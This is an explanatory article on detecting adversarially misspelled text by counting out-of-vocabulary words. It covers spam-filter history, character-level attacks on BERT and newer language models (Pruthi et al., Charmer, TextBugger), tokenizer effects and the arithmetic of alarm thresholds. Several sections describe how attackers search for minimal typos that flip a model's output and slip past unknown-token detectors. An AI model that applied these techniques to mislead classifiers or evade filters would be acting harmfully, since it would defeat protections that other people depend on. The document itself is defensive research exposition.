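# Out-of-vocabulary noise as a sign of adversarial text

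## Adversarial text and the idea that disguise is itself evidence

Adversarial text is text that someone has deliberately altered to make a language-processing model err while human readers still understand the original meaning. Spammers use it to get past mail filters, and researchers use it to test how easily a model fails. Many of the alterations are misspellings, which are usually missing from the model's vocabulary. This helps the attacker because the model loses the word, but the misspelling also makes the input unlike ordinary text, and a defender can measure that difference.

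*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives an example from film reviews. A sentiment classifier correctly labels "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive. Swapping two letters, so that "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful", changes the label to negative. So does dropping the "o" from "downbeat".

The attacking program chose these typos by trying every edit it was allowed until one flipped the answer. It edited only the inner letters of longer words, because people cope well with jumbled letters there. One such edit per sentence cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model that the researchers had tuned for this task, from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is worse than chance. People still recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 untouched ones.

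The target model is the model the attacker wants to mislead. Here it is a classifier, but it can also be a language model that answers questions. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and the model processes those tokens. A word that is not in the vocabulary is out of vocabulary (OOV). Some models replace every such word with a single placeholder, the unknown token (UNK), so "beuatiful" and "xqzt" become the same token. Others build the word from shorter pieces that are in the vocabulary, and for these models "out of vocabulary" means that the word has no token of its own.

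A change of letters inside a word is a character-level alteration. A word-level alteration replaces the whole word, typically with a synonym, and so usually leaves nothing misspelled. (*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a recent benchmark of defences, also counts sentence-level attacks, which rephrase.) Either way the formal condition is the same. Write $x$ for the original text, $\tilde{x}$ for the altered one and $F$ for the target model. In the notation of *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the attacker wants

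$$F(\tilde{x}) \neq F(x) \quad \text{while} \quad G(x,\tilde{x}) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $G$ is some measure of how far apart the two texts are, such as the number of altered characters, and $\epsilon$ is the most that the attacker allows. The older definition, taken over from work on images, demanded a change that people cannot perceive. In text that is hard to measure, so $G$ is a stand-in, and sometimes a poor one: a single replaced word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

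### Flagging an input or answering it correctly

A defender can aim for robustness, meaning that the model gives the right answer despite the alteration. Pruthi and colleagues count an input as safe only if the model's answer stays right under every edit available to the attacker. They pursue robustness by repairing the words before passing them to the classifier. Detection requires less, because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with the input, without knowing the right answer.

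A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) gives a simple example from mail filtering. A one-line rule that flagged every message containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. That rule would still discard twelve of every thousand legitimate messages, and Graham reckoned that for most users losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam.

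### Who notices a misspelling

Stealth is how little an adversarial text stands out, and it has to be judged separately for human readers and for machines. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) divides attacks into those meant to keep the text looking the same and those meant to keep its meaning the same. Misspelling a word is an attack of the first kind, and replacing it with a synonym is one of the second.

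Readers can understand a misspelling that swaps "l" for "1" or "s" for "$" because they recognise words partly by their shape and have the rest of the sentence to help them. As *SWE2* (2024), a work on detecting hate speech, points out, each character inside a model has its own unrelated code, and two strings are either equal or unequal. The attack works because of this rigidity, which also makes the misspelling easy for a machine to spot, since checking whether a string is on a list takes very little computation.

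Nearly the opposite is true of synonyms. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people texts from nine word-substitution attacks, mixed with untouched originals. The participants judged 60.33% of the attacked texts to be computer-altered (the true positive rate) and 21.43% of the originals (the false positive rate). The questionnaire had told them that programs alter texts by replacing words, and half of the texts in that part of it were altered, so someone skimming reviews would presumably suspect less. An automatic grammar checker found errors in only 17.7% of the attacked texts, while people reported errors in roughly 40%. A list of known words would catch even fewer attacked texts, because it would normally include the synonyms.

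(The same study is a reminder that many published attacks miss the definition given above. Participants assigned the correct sentiment to 71.86% of the attacked texts, against 88.78% of the originals, so a fair number of the substitutions had damaged the meaning as well as the model's answer.)

People do notice misspellings. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of their study because readers spot them easily and spelling checkers can undo them, and *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, concludes that such changes are a weak attack on any real system. That conclusion seems too quick. Noticing a typo is different from suspecting an attack, since honest people make typos all the time, and spammers and trolls need their messages to be understood more than they need them to look tidy. Some typos are also harder to spot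 than others. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gave ten people three seconds per sentence to find typos, and they were worse at finding them in the words that mattered most to the model than in the words that mattered least. The test was small, but it suggests that human reviewers may miss the typos most likely to affect the model.

### What spam filters learned from "V1agra"

The idea of treating disguise as evidence comes from e-mail filtering. Early filters looked for keywords such as "Viagra" or "FREE Offer", and spammers responded by writing "V1agra" and "FREEE Offer", according to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). These misspellings get past a fixed list of forbidden words because they aren't on it.

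In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) trained a filter on messages that people had already sorted into junk and legitimate mail. The filter learned from word counts which words suggested each category. It also used other evidence, including the percentage of characters in the subject line that are neither letters nor digits, which is high in subjects like "$$$$ BIG MONEY $$$$". They warned that no cut-off on this percentage could reliably separate junk from legitimate mail by itself, and used it only to adjust the probability that a message was junk.

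Graham's version of 2002, which made the method popular, is simple enough to follow by hand. He kept about 4,000 spams and 4,000 honest messages. For each word $w$, let $b$ be the number of times it occurs in the spam and $g$ the number of times it occurs in the honest mail, and let $B$ and $H$ be the numbers of messages in the two piles. The word's spam probability is

$$p(w) = \frac{b/B}{\,b/B + 2g/H\,}.$$

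The 2 counts honest occurrences double, so that the filter leans towards letting mail through. A word found 40 times in the spam and once in the honest mail would get 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0005), or about 0.95. Graham kept all values within fixed limits, at first .01 and .99, so that no word could settle the matter alone. When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral .5 and combines them:

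$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}.$$

The filter classifies a message as spam if $P$ exceeds .9. This calculation assumes that words occur independently, which is false, but the filter still worked. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), Graham reported that a refined version missed 4 of about 1,750 spams in a month. He had so far counted 5 false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, but did not much trust that rate because it was based on so few errors.

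Spammers then began to disguise words by misspelling them. In *So Far, So Good* (August 2003), Graham reported that every trick of concealment he had seen made spam easier to catch. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848, or odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of spam, and "V1agra" a probability of .9998, or about 5,000 to 1.

The reason lies in the denominator of the first formula. Honest people sometimes write "Viagra", in a joke or a news item, and every honest use lowers the word's probability. Almost nobody writes "V1agra" except to get past a filter, so $g$ is zero and nothing lowers the probability of the misspelled word.

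The size of the effect depends on the mailbox. Graham says in a note that much of his legitimate mail was about spam and therefore mentioned Viagra. Under the rule he described that January, a word seen only in spam scores .9999 if it has occurred more than ten times and .9998 otherwise. If someone's legitimate mail never named the drug, a plain "Viagra" would already score .9999, and the misspelling would add nothing. In general, then, a disguise the filter has seen before doesn't help the spammer, but it hurts the spammer only when the plain word also appears in legitimate mail. That is common, and it is when a filter most needs the extra evidence.

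Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, examined 28 million spams that the security firm Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% used some trick of concealment, and many of these tricks were in the formatting rather than the spelling. But the share with no tricks was rising, and he concluded that some senders had realised that trickery gave them away. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six releases of the SpamAssassin filter over 2.2 million spams from twelve years. Most tricks became rarer once a release had a rule against them, but illegal characters in the subject line rose from about 1% of spams to about 5% after the rule against them came in.

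### What the filter had to have seen

Graham's result depended on his filter having already seen "V1agra" in mail that he had marked as spam. He ignored words seen fewer than three times, and .9998 was his value for words seen ten times or fewer, so if the January rule still held in August, somewhere between three and ten sightings were enough. He gave words the filter had never seen a value of .4, reasoning that spam vocabulary tends to be all too familiar and a new word is probably innocent.

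A new misspelling therefore helps the spammer. It turns a word with a spam probability of .98 into one at .4, so close to neutral that it will rarely be among the fifteen that count. The filter still worked because the links, the headers and the other sales talk remained as evidence of spam. Graham said that to get past the filter, a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message. The classifier in the film-review example has no such protection, because one altered word was enough to defeat it.

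Whether a filter can learn disguises from past examples depends on how many disguises there are. Route Fifty's *50 ways to please your lover, and other spam tricks, continue* (2004) reports that an anti-spam company counted a little over 50 ways in which spammers had written "Viagra" in 2003. A filter can learn fifty strings in a few weeks. SpamAssassin had a hand-written rule that covered four of the misspellings, but not "Viagara". American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* cites a half-joking count by Rob Cockerham of 600,426,974,379,824,381,952 possible spellings, and notes that a program could produce random variants automatically. Labelled examples of past disguises are close to useless against an attacker who does that, because no string need ever occur twice.

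Graham saw a way round this, though he didn't need it yet. If spammers became good enough at obscuring words, he wrote in a note to the January article, a filter could strip out the spaces and punctuation and use a dictionary to find the words underneath, and finding them that way "would in itself be evidence of spam". The evidence is then that somebody has hidden a word, rather than that a particular string has appeared in spam before, so a detector can look for it even when the particular disguise is new.

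Such a detector relies on an accurate model of how honest people write rather than on labelled attacks, and honest writing varies from place to place. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) searched real comments for the disguised offensive words produced by TextBugger, an attack program known for imitating human typos. It found 51.6% of them on Reddit and 7.1% in the comments under online news. Those spellings would therefore be much stronger evidence of an attack in news comments than on Reddit, where people already write about half of them unprompted.

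## What the target model receives when words are misspelled

When a detector looks for disguise in general, rather than for known disguises such as "V1agra", its findings depend partly on the target model's tokenizer, because different tokenizers turn the same typo into very different inputs. The film review in which "beautiful" became "beuatiful" is a convenient test.

### One typo in three tokenizers

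A whole-word model, which replaces every unlisted word with UNK, receives "a triumph, relentless and UNK in its downbeat darkness" and has to classify the review from the remaining words. UNKs are the easiest trace for a detector to find, since it only has to count them, but unattacked text contains them too. In the film reviews that Pruthi and colleagues used, 5.25% of the words in the test set never appeared in the training set, so a word list drawn from the training reviews would miss at least that share even without an attack.

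A word-piece model such as BERT has a token for "beautiful" but none for "beuatiful", so its tokenizer splits the misspelling into fragments, perhaps "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful" (the exact split depends on the vocabulary). The model would then receive four tokens instead of one, and none of them is the unknown-word token.

The fragments of a misspelled word retain some information about it, but the model can use that information only if it has learned what the fragments stand for. The model receives each token as a number that doesn't show its letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe and Clymo, 2026) points out that a model must therefore learn to connect all the token sequences that misspellings produce with the same underlying word. The paper's method adds information about a token's letters to the numbers that represent it, and models trained this way improved on standard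 benchmarks as well as on spelling tasks. A detector can look for words that break into unusually many pieces, or for pieces that rarely appear next to each other. Surnames, drug names and foreign words break up in the same way, so a few fragments are only weak evidence of adversarial text.

A byte-level model has no word list. It processes the bytes in which a computer stores text, which for ordinary English means one number per letter. The word "beautiful" arrives as 98, 101, 97, 117, 116, 105, 102, 117, 108, and "beuatiful" arrives as the same nine numbers with the third and fourth swapped. Every byte is in the model's vocabulary and the input is the same length, so the only trace of the misspelling is an unusual order of bytes. To detect it, a detector needs either a model of which byte sequences are normal or a dictionary in which to look up the reassembled word.

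Evidence is mixed on whether byte-level input makes models more robust to typos, even though a swap changes little of that input. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of models with different tokenizers, found that the byte-level model ByT5 lost 6% of its accuracy with English spelling errors, while a model using the TokenMonster tokenizer lost 10%. With Turkish spelling errors, ByT5 lost 10% and the TokenMonster model lost 4%. Over all the tests of this kind, both models lost 4%.

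Most current large language models use tokenizers that start from bytes and merge frequent runs of bytes into longer tokens. These tokenizers can encode any text, so a detector that looks for unknown tokens will never find one. A typo instead splits a word into fragments, much as it does in BERT.

A defender can still check words against a separate dictionary before the text reaches the model. "Beuatiful" is missing from an English dictionary however the target's tokenizer handles it. The tokenizer determines which signs the defender gets without this check, and it also affects how much damage a typo can do.

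### Why fragments gave the attacker more room

In 2019 Pruthi and colleagues found that models that keep part of a misspelled word do worse than models that lose the whole word, the opposite of what one would expect. They ran their inner-letter attack on four sentiment classifiers, including BERT. The attack could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The last column of the table is based on the classifiers' accuracies.

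| What the classifier receives | Accuracy, no attack | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits | Correct answers lost to one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Whole words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% |
| Characters only | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% |

BERT was the most accurate classifier on clean text, but a single edit made it less accurate than the whole-word model. BERT also differs from the other three models in its architecture and training, so it is fairer to compare the whole-word and character-only models, which share a design. The whole-word model was more robust in that comparison too. BERT was also vulnerable outside film reviews. On 200 sentence pairs that it had to classify as paraphrases or not, one edit reduced its accuracy from 89% to 60%, and two edits reduced it to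 31%. The two-edit figures may understate the damage two edits can do, because the attacking program kept its best first edit and then looked for a second, instead of trying every pair of edits.

Misspellings give an attacker fewer distinct inputs to try against a whole-word model than against a word-piece or character model. A whole-word model almost always receives UNK when "beautiful" is misspelled. If it still answers correctly with UNK in that place, other misspellings of the word are unlikely to help the attacker. A word-piece or character model receives a new input for each misspelling, so the attacker can keep trying until one produces a wrong answer.

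Pruthi and colleagues put a number on this, which they call sensitivity. Take a sentence $s$ and its $n$ altered versions $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$. Let $W$ be whatever program repairs the spelling before classification, and let $V$ be the step that turns text into the classifier's input. Then

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right],$$

where $\#_u$ counts the distinct inputs and $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over sentences. A value near 1 means that every edit gives the attacker something new to try. A value near 0 means that nearly all edits look alike to the classifier.

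Suppose, for example, that there is no repair program, so $W$ changes nothing. "Beautiful" has seven inner letters, so swapping two adjacent ones can produce six misspellings: "baeutiful", "beuatiful", "beatuiful", "beauitful", "beautfiul" and "beautiufl". A whole-word model turns all six into UNK, so it receives one distinct input out of six, or 0.17. A byte-level model receives six distinct inputs out of six, or 1.

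In a second sentence, the word under attack is "diary", which allows two swaps, "dairy" and "diray". The whole-word model receives "dairy" as an ordinary word and "diray" as UNK, which makes two distinct inputs out of two. Its average over both sentences rises to (0.17 + 1)/2, or about 0.58, while the byte-level model stays at 1. The other way to attack a whole-word model is to turn one listed word into another, as "dairy" does, and this leaves no UNK to count.

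The difference is much larger for added letters. "Beautiful" has eight gaps between its letters, each of which can take any of 26 letters, so there are 208 possible insertions. Seven of them duplicate others (for example, putting an "e" before or after the "e" gives the same string), which leaves 201 different strings. A whole-word model turns all 201 into the same UNK, so its sensitivity is about 0.005, compared with 0.97 for the byte-level model.

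The accuracies are consistent with this account. BERT kept 64.1% accuracy against a chosen swap but only 46.2% against a chosen insertion, a gap of almost 18 points. The gap was about 4 points (64.3% and 60.0%) for the whole-word model, which receives UNK for nearly every misspelling. In the paper's measurements, sensitivity to insertions was 0.8% for whole-word classifiers and 19.2% for the others when the simplest version of a word-repairing program was in place.

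Retraining BERT on typos hardly helped. Further training on attacked examples that had fooled it raised its score against one chosen edit from 45.8% to 47.0%, while training on random typos lowered it to 41.0%. The retrained models had learned the examples they were given, but attacks on new words still worked. This isn't surprising, since each word has so many possible fragment sequences.

Low sensitivity also helps a detector by giving it a single sign to look for, since 201 misspellings of "beautiful" all look the same to the model. But it makes the classifier less accurate, and few people would now give up BERT's extra 11 points on clean text to make detection easier.

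### How little a strong attack has to change

Changing only inner letters keeps each word readable, but an attacker only needs the sentence to stay readable. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) allowed insertions, deletions and replacements anywhere, including spaces and punctuation. They counted how many character edits their attack, Charmer, needed against BERT classifiers on five text datasets. They also counted how many of the sentences attacked by Charmer and the older TextBugger contained an unknown token.

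| Text set and task | Charmer's success rate | Average character edits | Sentences with UNK, Charmer | Sentences with UNK, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 1.47 | 0% | 29% |
| AG-News: topic of news items | 98.5% | 3.68 | 0% | 48% |
| MNLI-m: does one sentence follow from another? | 100% | 1.14 | 0% | 32% |
| RTE: the same question, other texts | 97.0% | 1.55 | 0% | 17% |
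| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 97.7% | 1.94 | 11% | 50% |

Reviews in this set average about 106 characters, so 1.47 edits change roughly one character in seventy. News items are longer (up to 844 characters) and need more edits, but fewer than four. Two character edits can fall in the same word, so the number of altered words may be even lower.

For a detector, the zeros matter more than the success rates. BERT's list of fragments includes all the ordinary letters, so its tokenizer can spell out almost any typo without using UNK. An unknown token appears only when a word contains a character missing from the list. The researchers limited Charmer to characters already found in each text set. The film reviews contain 55 different characters and the QNLI texts 233, including some that BERT doesn't know, which account for the 11%. The unknown tokens contributed almost nothing to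 the attack, since Charmer's success rate on QNLI stayed at 97.68% and its average number of edits rose only from 1.94 to 1.95 when the researchers removed those characters.

TextBugger produces unknown tokens on purpose, partly by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е" for the Latin "e". It is also weaker than Charmer, succeeding on 68% of the reviews and needing 6 edits on average. A detector that flags UNK in BERT's input would catch a fair share of the texts TextBugger altered, but none of Charmer's on four of the five text sets.

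Charmer's edits vary in how much trace they leave. The most common ones insert punctuation and symbols, as when "came into force" becomes "came into for$ce". A dollar sign inside a word is rare in ordinary typing, and a simple rule could find it. Other edits leave almost no trace. In one MNLI-m sentence, Charmer changed "not able to be searched" to "Got able to be searched", which contains only real words. This edit also removes the negation that the meaning depends on, so it is doubtful whether the result counts as adversarial text at all. The older attack by Pruthi and colleagues, run on the same texts for comparison, changed "likes" to "lies" in "Everyone really likes the newest benefits". A dictionary check would not flag the altered sentence, although a reader would notice the error.

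Larger models were also vulnerable. A faster version of Charmer changed 95% of Llama 2-Chat's correct answers on film reviews, with an average of 2.55 edits. Llama 2-Chat is an open language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters.

When there are no unknown tokens, a detector has to rely on word fragments, and there is some evidence that these carry a usable signal. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put random keyboard typos into 10% of the words in school arithmetic problems and gave them to Llama 3.1, a newer model of similar size. The typos lengthened the average problem from 59 tokens to 62 and lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 64.2%. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" instead lengthened it to 63 tokens, but accuracy only fell to 68.6%. Length is therefore a poor sign of trouble. The degree to which typos had broken up familiar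 tokens was a better one, and across a larger set of examples it was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong.

However, fragmentation is better evidence of a typo than of a mistake by the model. In this experiment, swapped letters broke up as many tokens as keyboard slips did but lowered accuracy by only about one point. The fragmentation scores also appear to measure how many of the clean text's tokens have disappeared, and a detector never has the clean text. It needs a substitute that it can compute from the suspicious text alone, such as the number of characters per token. Zhu and colleagues report that a tokenizer-level defence detected fragmentation reliably, though it could not recover the original words. But they altered one word in ten, while an attack like Charmer may alter only one word in the whole review.

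### How well current models cope with typos

Newer language models handle misspelled text far better than BERT did, at least when no attacker has chosen the misspellings. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by roughly 2%. They also tested other small changes to words, such as splitting them, merging them and adding spaces. The most harmful of these changes lowered scores across six benchmarks by an average of about 6.5% for Opus 4.5 and about 9.3% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Scores for open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters fell by between 7% and 9.4%, so the commercial models had no great advantage.

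Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates how people mistype on keyboards and used it to test 18 open models. With typos in 10% of the words of English texts, the average score fell from 62.3 to 58.8 for the Qwen models and from 57.5 to 55.8 for the OLMo models, but rose slightly for the Gemma models, from 56.4 to 57.5. Scores fell more in other languages, by 11.9% for Gemma in Russian and 17.5% for Qwen in Bengali. Typos lowered scores much less on a classification task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on arithmetic in several steps.

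The results of Zhu and colleagues look less reassuring. When 10% of the words contained typos, GPT-5.4's average score over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard slips and to 85.8% with swaps. With extended reasoning on, keyboard slips lowered the average from 90.5% to 75.8%. It is odd that reasoning made the drop larger, and because this model was tested on only 100 examples per benchmark, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

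Part of the disagreement probably comes from numbers. Zhao's program never changes them, whereas damaged numbers account for most of the failures that Zhu's group analysed in arithmetic problems. If a typo turns 15 apples into 16, a human reader cannot recover the right answer either, so such failures are weak evidence of how well a model reads misspelled words.

The closest measurement for classification is *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested 41 open models on sorting users' requests by intent, without task-specific training. Among the 28 that did reasonably well on clean text, random typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 26 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B lost the least, while the slightly older Qwen2-7B, which had the highest accuracy on clean requests, lost almost nine times as much. The test used 500 requests and a single random set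 of typos, so the exact ranking may not hold, but the spread is wide enough that a defender should test the target model itself rather than rely on its reputation.

All four of these studies used random typos, and a model that handles a random typo may still fail on one that an attacker has picked from hundreds. The studies therefore don't show that a search like Charmer's would fail against GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.5. They do mean that a detector's false alarms now do more harm than they did when one typo was likely to mislead the model. A current model will answer most misspelled inputs correctly, so each false alarm blocks a request that would probably have succeeded.

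An attack is harder when the attacker cannot test edits on the target and has to misspell words blindly. Across the four open models that Zhu and colleagues tested most thoroughly, average accuracy fell from 74% to about 60% with typos in one word in ten. It fell below 40% only with typos in three words in ten, and text with that many typos is easy to flag.

The damage also depends on the kind of typo. Zhao and colleagues found that one Gemma model's arithmetic accuracy was 46.9% with typos made without regard to the keyboard, and 53.8% with the same number of human-like typos. They suspect that the model's training text contained similar human errors. English-speaking judges found 10 of 15 sentences with the human-like typos natural, but only about 5 of 15 with the cruder ones. An attacker who cannot query the target therefore does more damage with typos that people seldom make, which a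 detector with a good model of ordinary typing should also rate as most suspicious. An attacker who can query the target repeatedly may need only one or two edits that could pass for accidental typos.

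## Counting unknown words and setting the alarm

The simplest detector of misspelled text counts out-of-vocabulary (OOV) words, which are words missing from a list. It splits the input at spaces and punctuation, looks up each word, and flags the text if the count reaches a threshold. The count is the anomaly score, which measures how unlike ordinary text an input is. The defender uses their own list, so the target model's tokenizer doesn't affect the count.

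Unaltered text also contains OOV words, so the threshold has to allow for them. In the film reviews that Pruthi and colleagues used, 5.25% of words were OOV. At that rate, a 20-word text contains about one OOV word on average (20 × 0.0525 = 1.05).

### Twenty words

Suppose for now that every word has the same 5.25% chance of being OOV, regardless of the words around it. The number $K_n$ of OOV words in an ordinary text of $n$ words then follows the binomial distribution. With $p = 0.0525$,

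$$P(K_n = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For 20 words, this gives no OOV words in 34.0% of ordinary texts, one in 37.7%, two in 19.8% and three in 6.6%. The remaining 1.9% have four or more, which is the false positive rate of an alarm set at four OOV words.

Suppose an attacker misspells $m$ words that were on the list, and none of the misspellings is on it. All $m$ words then count as OOV. The other $20-m$ words behave as before, so the alarm goes off if at least $4-m$ of them are OOV. With one misspelled word, at least three of the other 19 must be OOV by chance, which has a probability of 7.5%. With three misspelled words, one OOV word among the other 17 is enough, and the probability rises to $1 - 0.9475^{17}$, or 60.0%. The same calculation for other thresholds gives the following rates.

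| Alarm at | Ordinary texts flagged | One word shifted | Two words | Three words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOV words | 28.3% | 64.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 OOV words | 8.5% | 26.3% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 OOV words | 1.9% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 5 OOV words | 0.3% | 1.6% | 6.5% | 22.4% | 57.8% |

An efficient attack on a short text often needs only one or two edits, so the columns for one and two altered words matter most. With the alarm set at three OOV words or higher, the detector misses most texts with one altered word. With the alarm set at two, it catches 64% of them and every text with two altered words, but it also flags more than a quarter of unaltered texts.

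A better word list helps more than a better threshold. The 8,544 reviews in Pruthi's main collection contain just over 16,000 different words, while a second collection of 54,000 film reviews, which the researchers used as a fallback, contains more than 78,000. If a longer list cut the ordinary OOV rate to 1%, an alarm at two OOV words would flag 1.7% of ordinary texts, 17% of texts with one shifted word and all texts with two. But a longer list also contains more words that a typo can produce, and a list gathered from what people have typed probably contains some of their typos.

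### Two hundred words

At the original rate of 5.25%, an ordinary text of 200 words contains 10.5 OOV words on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.0525 \times 0.9475}$, or about 3.2. To keep the false positive rate at 1.9%, the alarm threshold has to be 18 OOV words. Three shifted words then trigger the alarm about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the short text. Detection becomes more likely than not at eight shifted words, which trigger the alarm 56% of the time, compared with 43% for seven.

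The general rule follows from the same quantities. An ordinary text of $n$ words has an expected count of $np$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Put the threshold $z$ standard deviations above the expected count. Shifting $m$ words raises the expected count by $m(1-p)$, slightly less than $m$, because each shifted word takes the place of one that had a small chance of counting anyway. The alarm has an even chance of going off when this rise reaches the threshold:

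$$m(1-p) = z\sqrt{np(1-p)}, \quad\text{so}\quad m = z\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\,\sqrt{n}.$$

A false positive rate of 1.9% corresponds to a $z$ of about 2.08, and with $p = 0.0525$ the formula becomes $m \approx 0.49\sqrt{n}$, or roughly half the square root of the number of words. The detector therefore needs about 7 shifted words in a text of 200 (3.5%), about 22 in a text of 2,000 (1.1%) and about 69 in a text of 20,000 (0.35%). The formula is too crude for very short texts, where one more OOV word changes the odds a great deal.

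Whether long texts favour the defender therefore depends on the attack. They do if the attacker has to misspell a fixed share of the words, as someone who cannot test edits on the target might. Misspelling one word in ten puts 20 misspellings in a text of 200 words, enough to pass the threshold of 18 on their own. But if a few edits are enough however long the text is, longer texts favour the attacker, who can also add correctly spelled filler until the misspellings are within the normal variation.

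A detector can counter padding by scoring short stretches separately, but dividing a 200-word text into 20-word stretches gives ten chances of a false alarm. With the threshold at four OOV words per stretch, about 17% of ordinary 200-word texts would have at least one flagged stretch. Raising the threshold to five lowers that to 3.1%. A stretch with four shifted words would then set off the alarm 58% of the time, compared with about 15% when the detector counts over the whole text. If the attacker spreads the four words over four stretches, the chance of any alarm falls to about 8%, so scoring by stretch helps only against alterations that lie close together.

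### Why the threshold has to come from real traffic

All of these figures wrongly assume that OOV words occur independently. A text that mentions an unfamiliar name once is likely to mention it again. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church (2000) put the chance of a document mentioning a name such as Noriega twice closer to $p/2$ than to $p^2$, where $p$ here is the chance of one mention. If a name appears in one document in a thousand, independence would predict two mentions in one document in a million, while Church's rule of thumb predicts them in about one in two thousand.

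Counting each distinct OOV word once removes the repeats and loses little evidence of an attack, since an attacker seldom needs to repeat the same misspelling many times. Different OOV words still cluster by subject, however. A review of a Korean film contains several Korean names, and a question about a prescription may contain three drug names and a dosage abbreviation.

Suppose nine texts in ten have an OOV rate of 3% and the tenth, on a specialised subject, has a rate of 25.5%. The average is still 5.25%. If the detector checks 20 words and raises an alarm when four or more are unknown, it flags 0.3% of the general texts and 79% of the specialised ones. The overall false positive rate is 8.1%, instead of the 1.9% it would be if every text had the average OOV rate, and about 97% of the false alarms fall on the specialised texts. A defender who set the threshold from the average alone would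 underestimate the false positive rate by a factor of about four, and people who write about the specialised subject would keep getting flagged.

The binomial calculation helps in judging whether a count could work at all, but to choose the alarm threshold the defender needs a sample of the system's own ordinary inputs, grouped by length. The detector counts the OOV words in each text, and for each length group the defender picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than an acceptable share of the texts. The sample has to be fairly large. At a false positive rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 texts contains only about ten false alarms, give or take three, while a sample of 10,000 gives the rate to within about a tenth of its value. The defender also has to repeat the process from time to time, because new product names and slang are counted as OOV words.

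Even a threshold set this way will be somewhat off. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, tuned a detector of rare replacement words on film reviews from two collections so that it flagged at most 10% of the unaltered ones. On fresh reviews, it flagged 9.3% from one collection and 11.4% from the other. That drift is modest, but the rate could shift much more if the threshold were carried over from film reviews to customer e-mails.

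### When nearly all alarms are false

In its best result, the same detector caught 92.0% of attacked texts and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unattacked ones. Mozes and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of each, so about 91% of the alarms were real. At the same rates, that share would be lower in most systems, because attacks make up less than half of the texts they receive.

Suppose that one input in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 92 of them. It also flags 9.3% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, which is 9,291. Only 92 of the 9,383 alarms are real, or about 1%. Written out for any share of attacks $\pi$, true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$,

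$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.92}{0.001 \times 0.92 + 0.999 \times 0.093} \approx 0.0098.$$

Catching more attacks hardly changes this, because even if a detector caught all 100, almost 99% of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.93%, would make 9% of the alarms real.

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by $t/f$, which here is about 10. The odds start at 1 to 999, so for half of the alarms to be real, the true positive rate has to be 999 times the false positive rate. The word count's highest ratio in the table above is about 180, with the alarm set at five and when four words are shifted. When only one word is shifted, no threshold in the table gives a ratio above 5.

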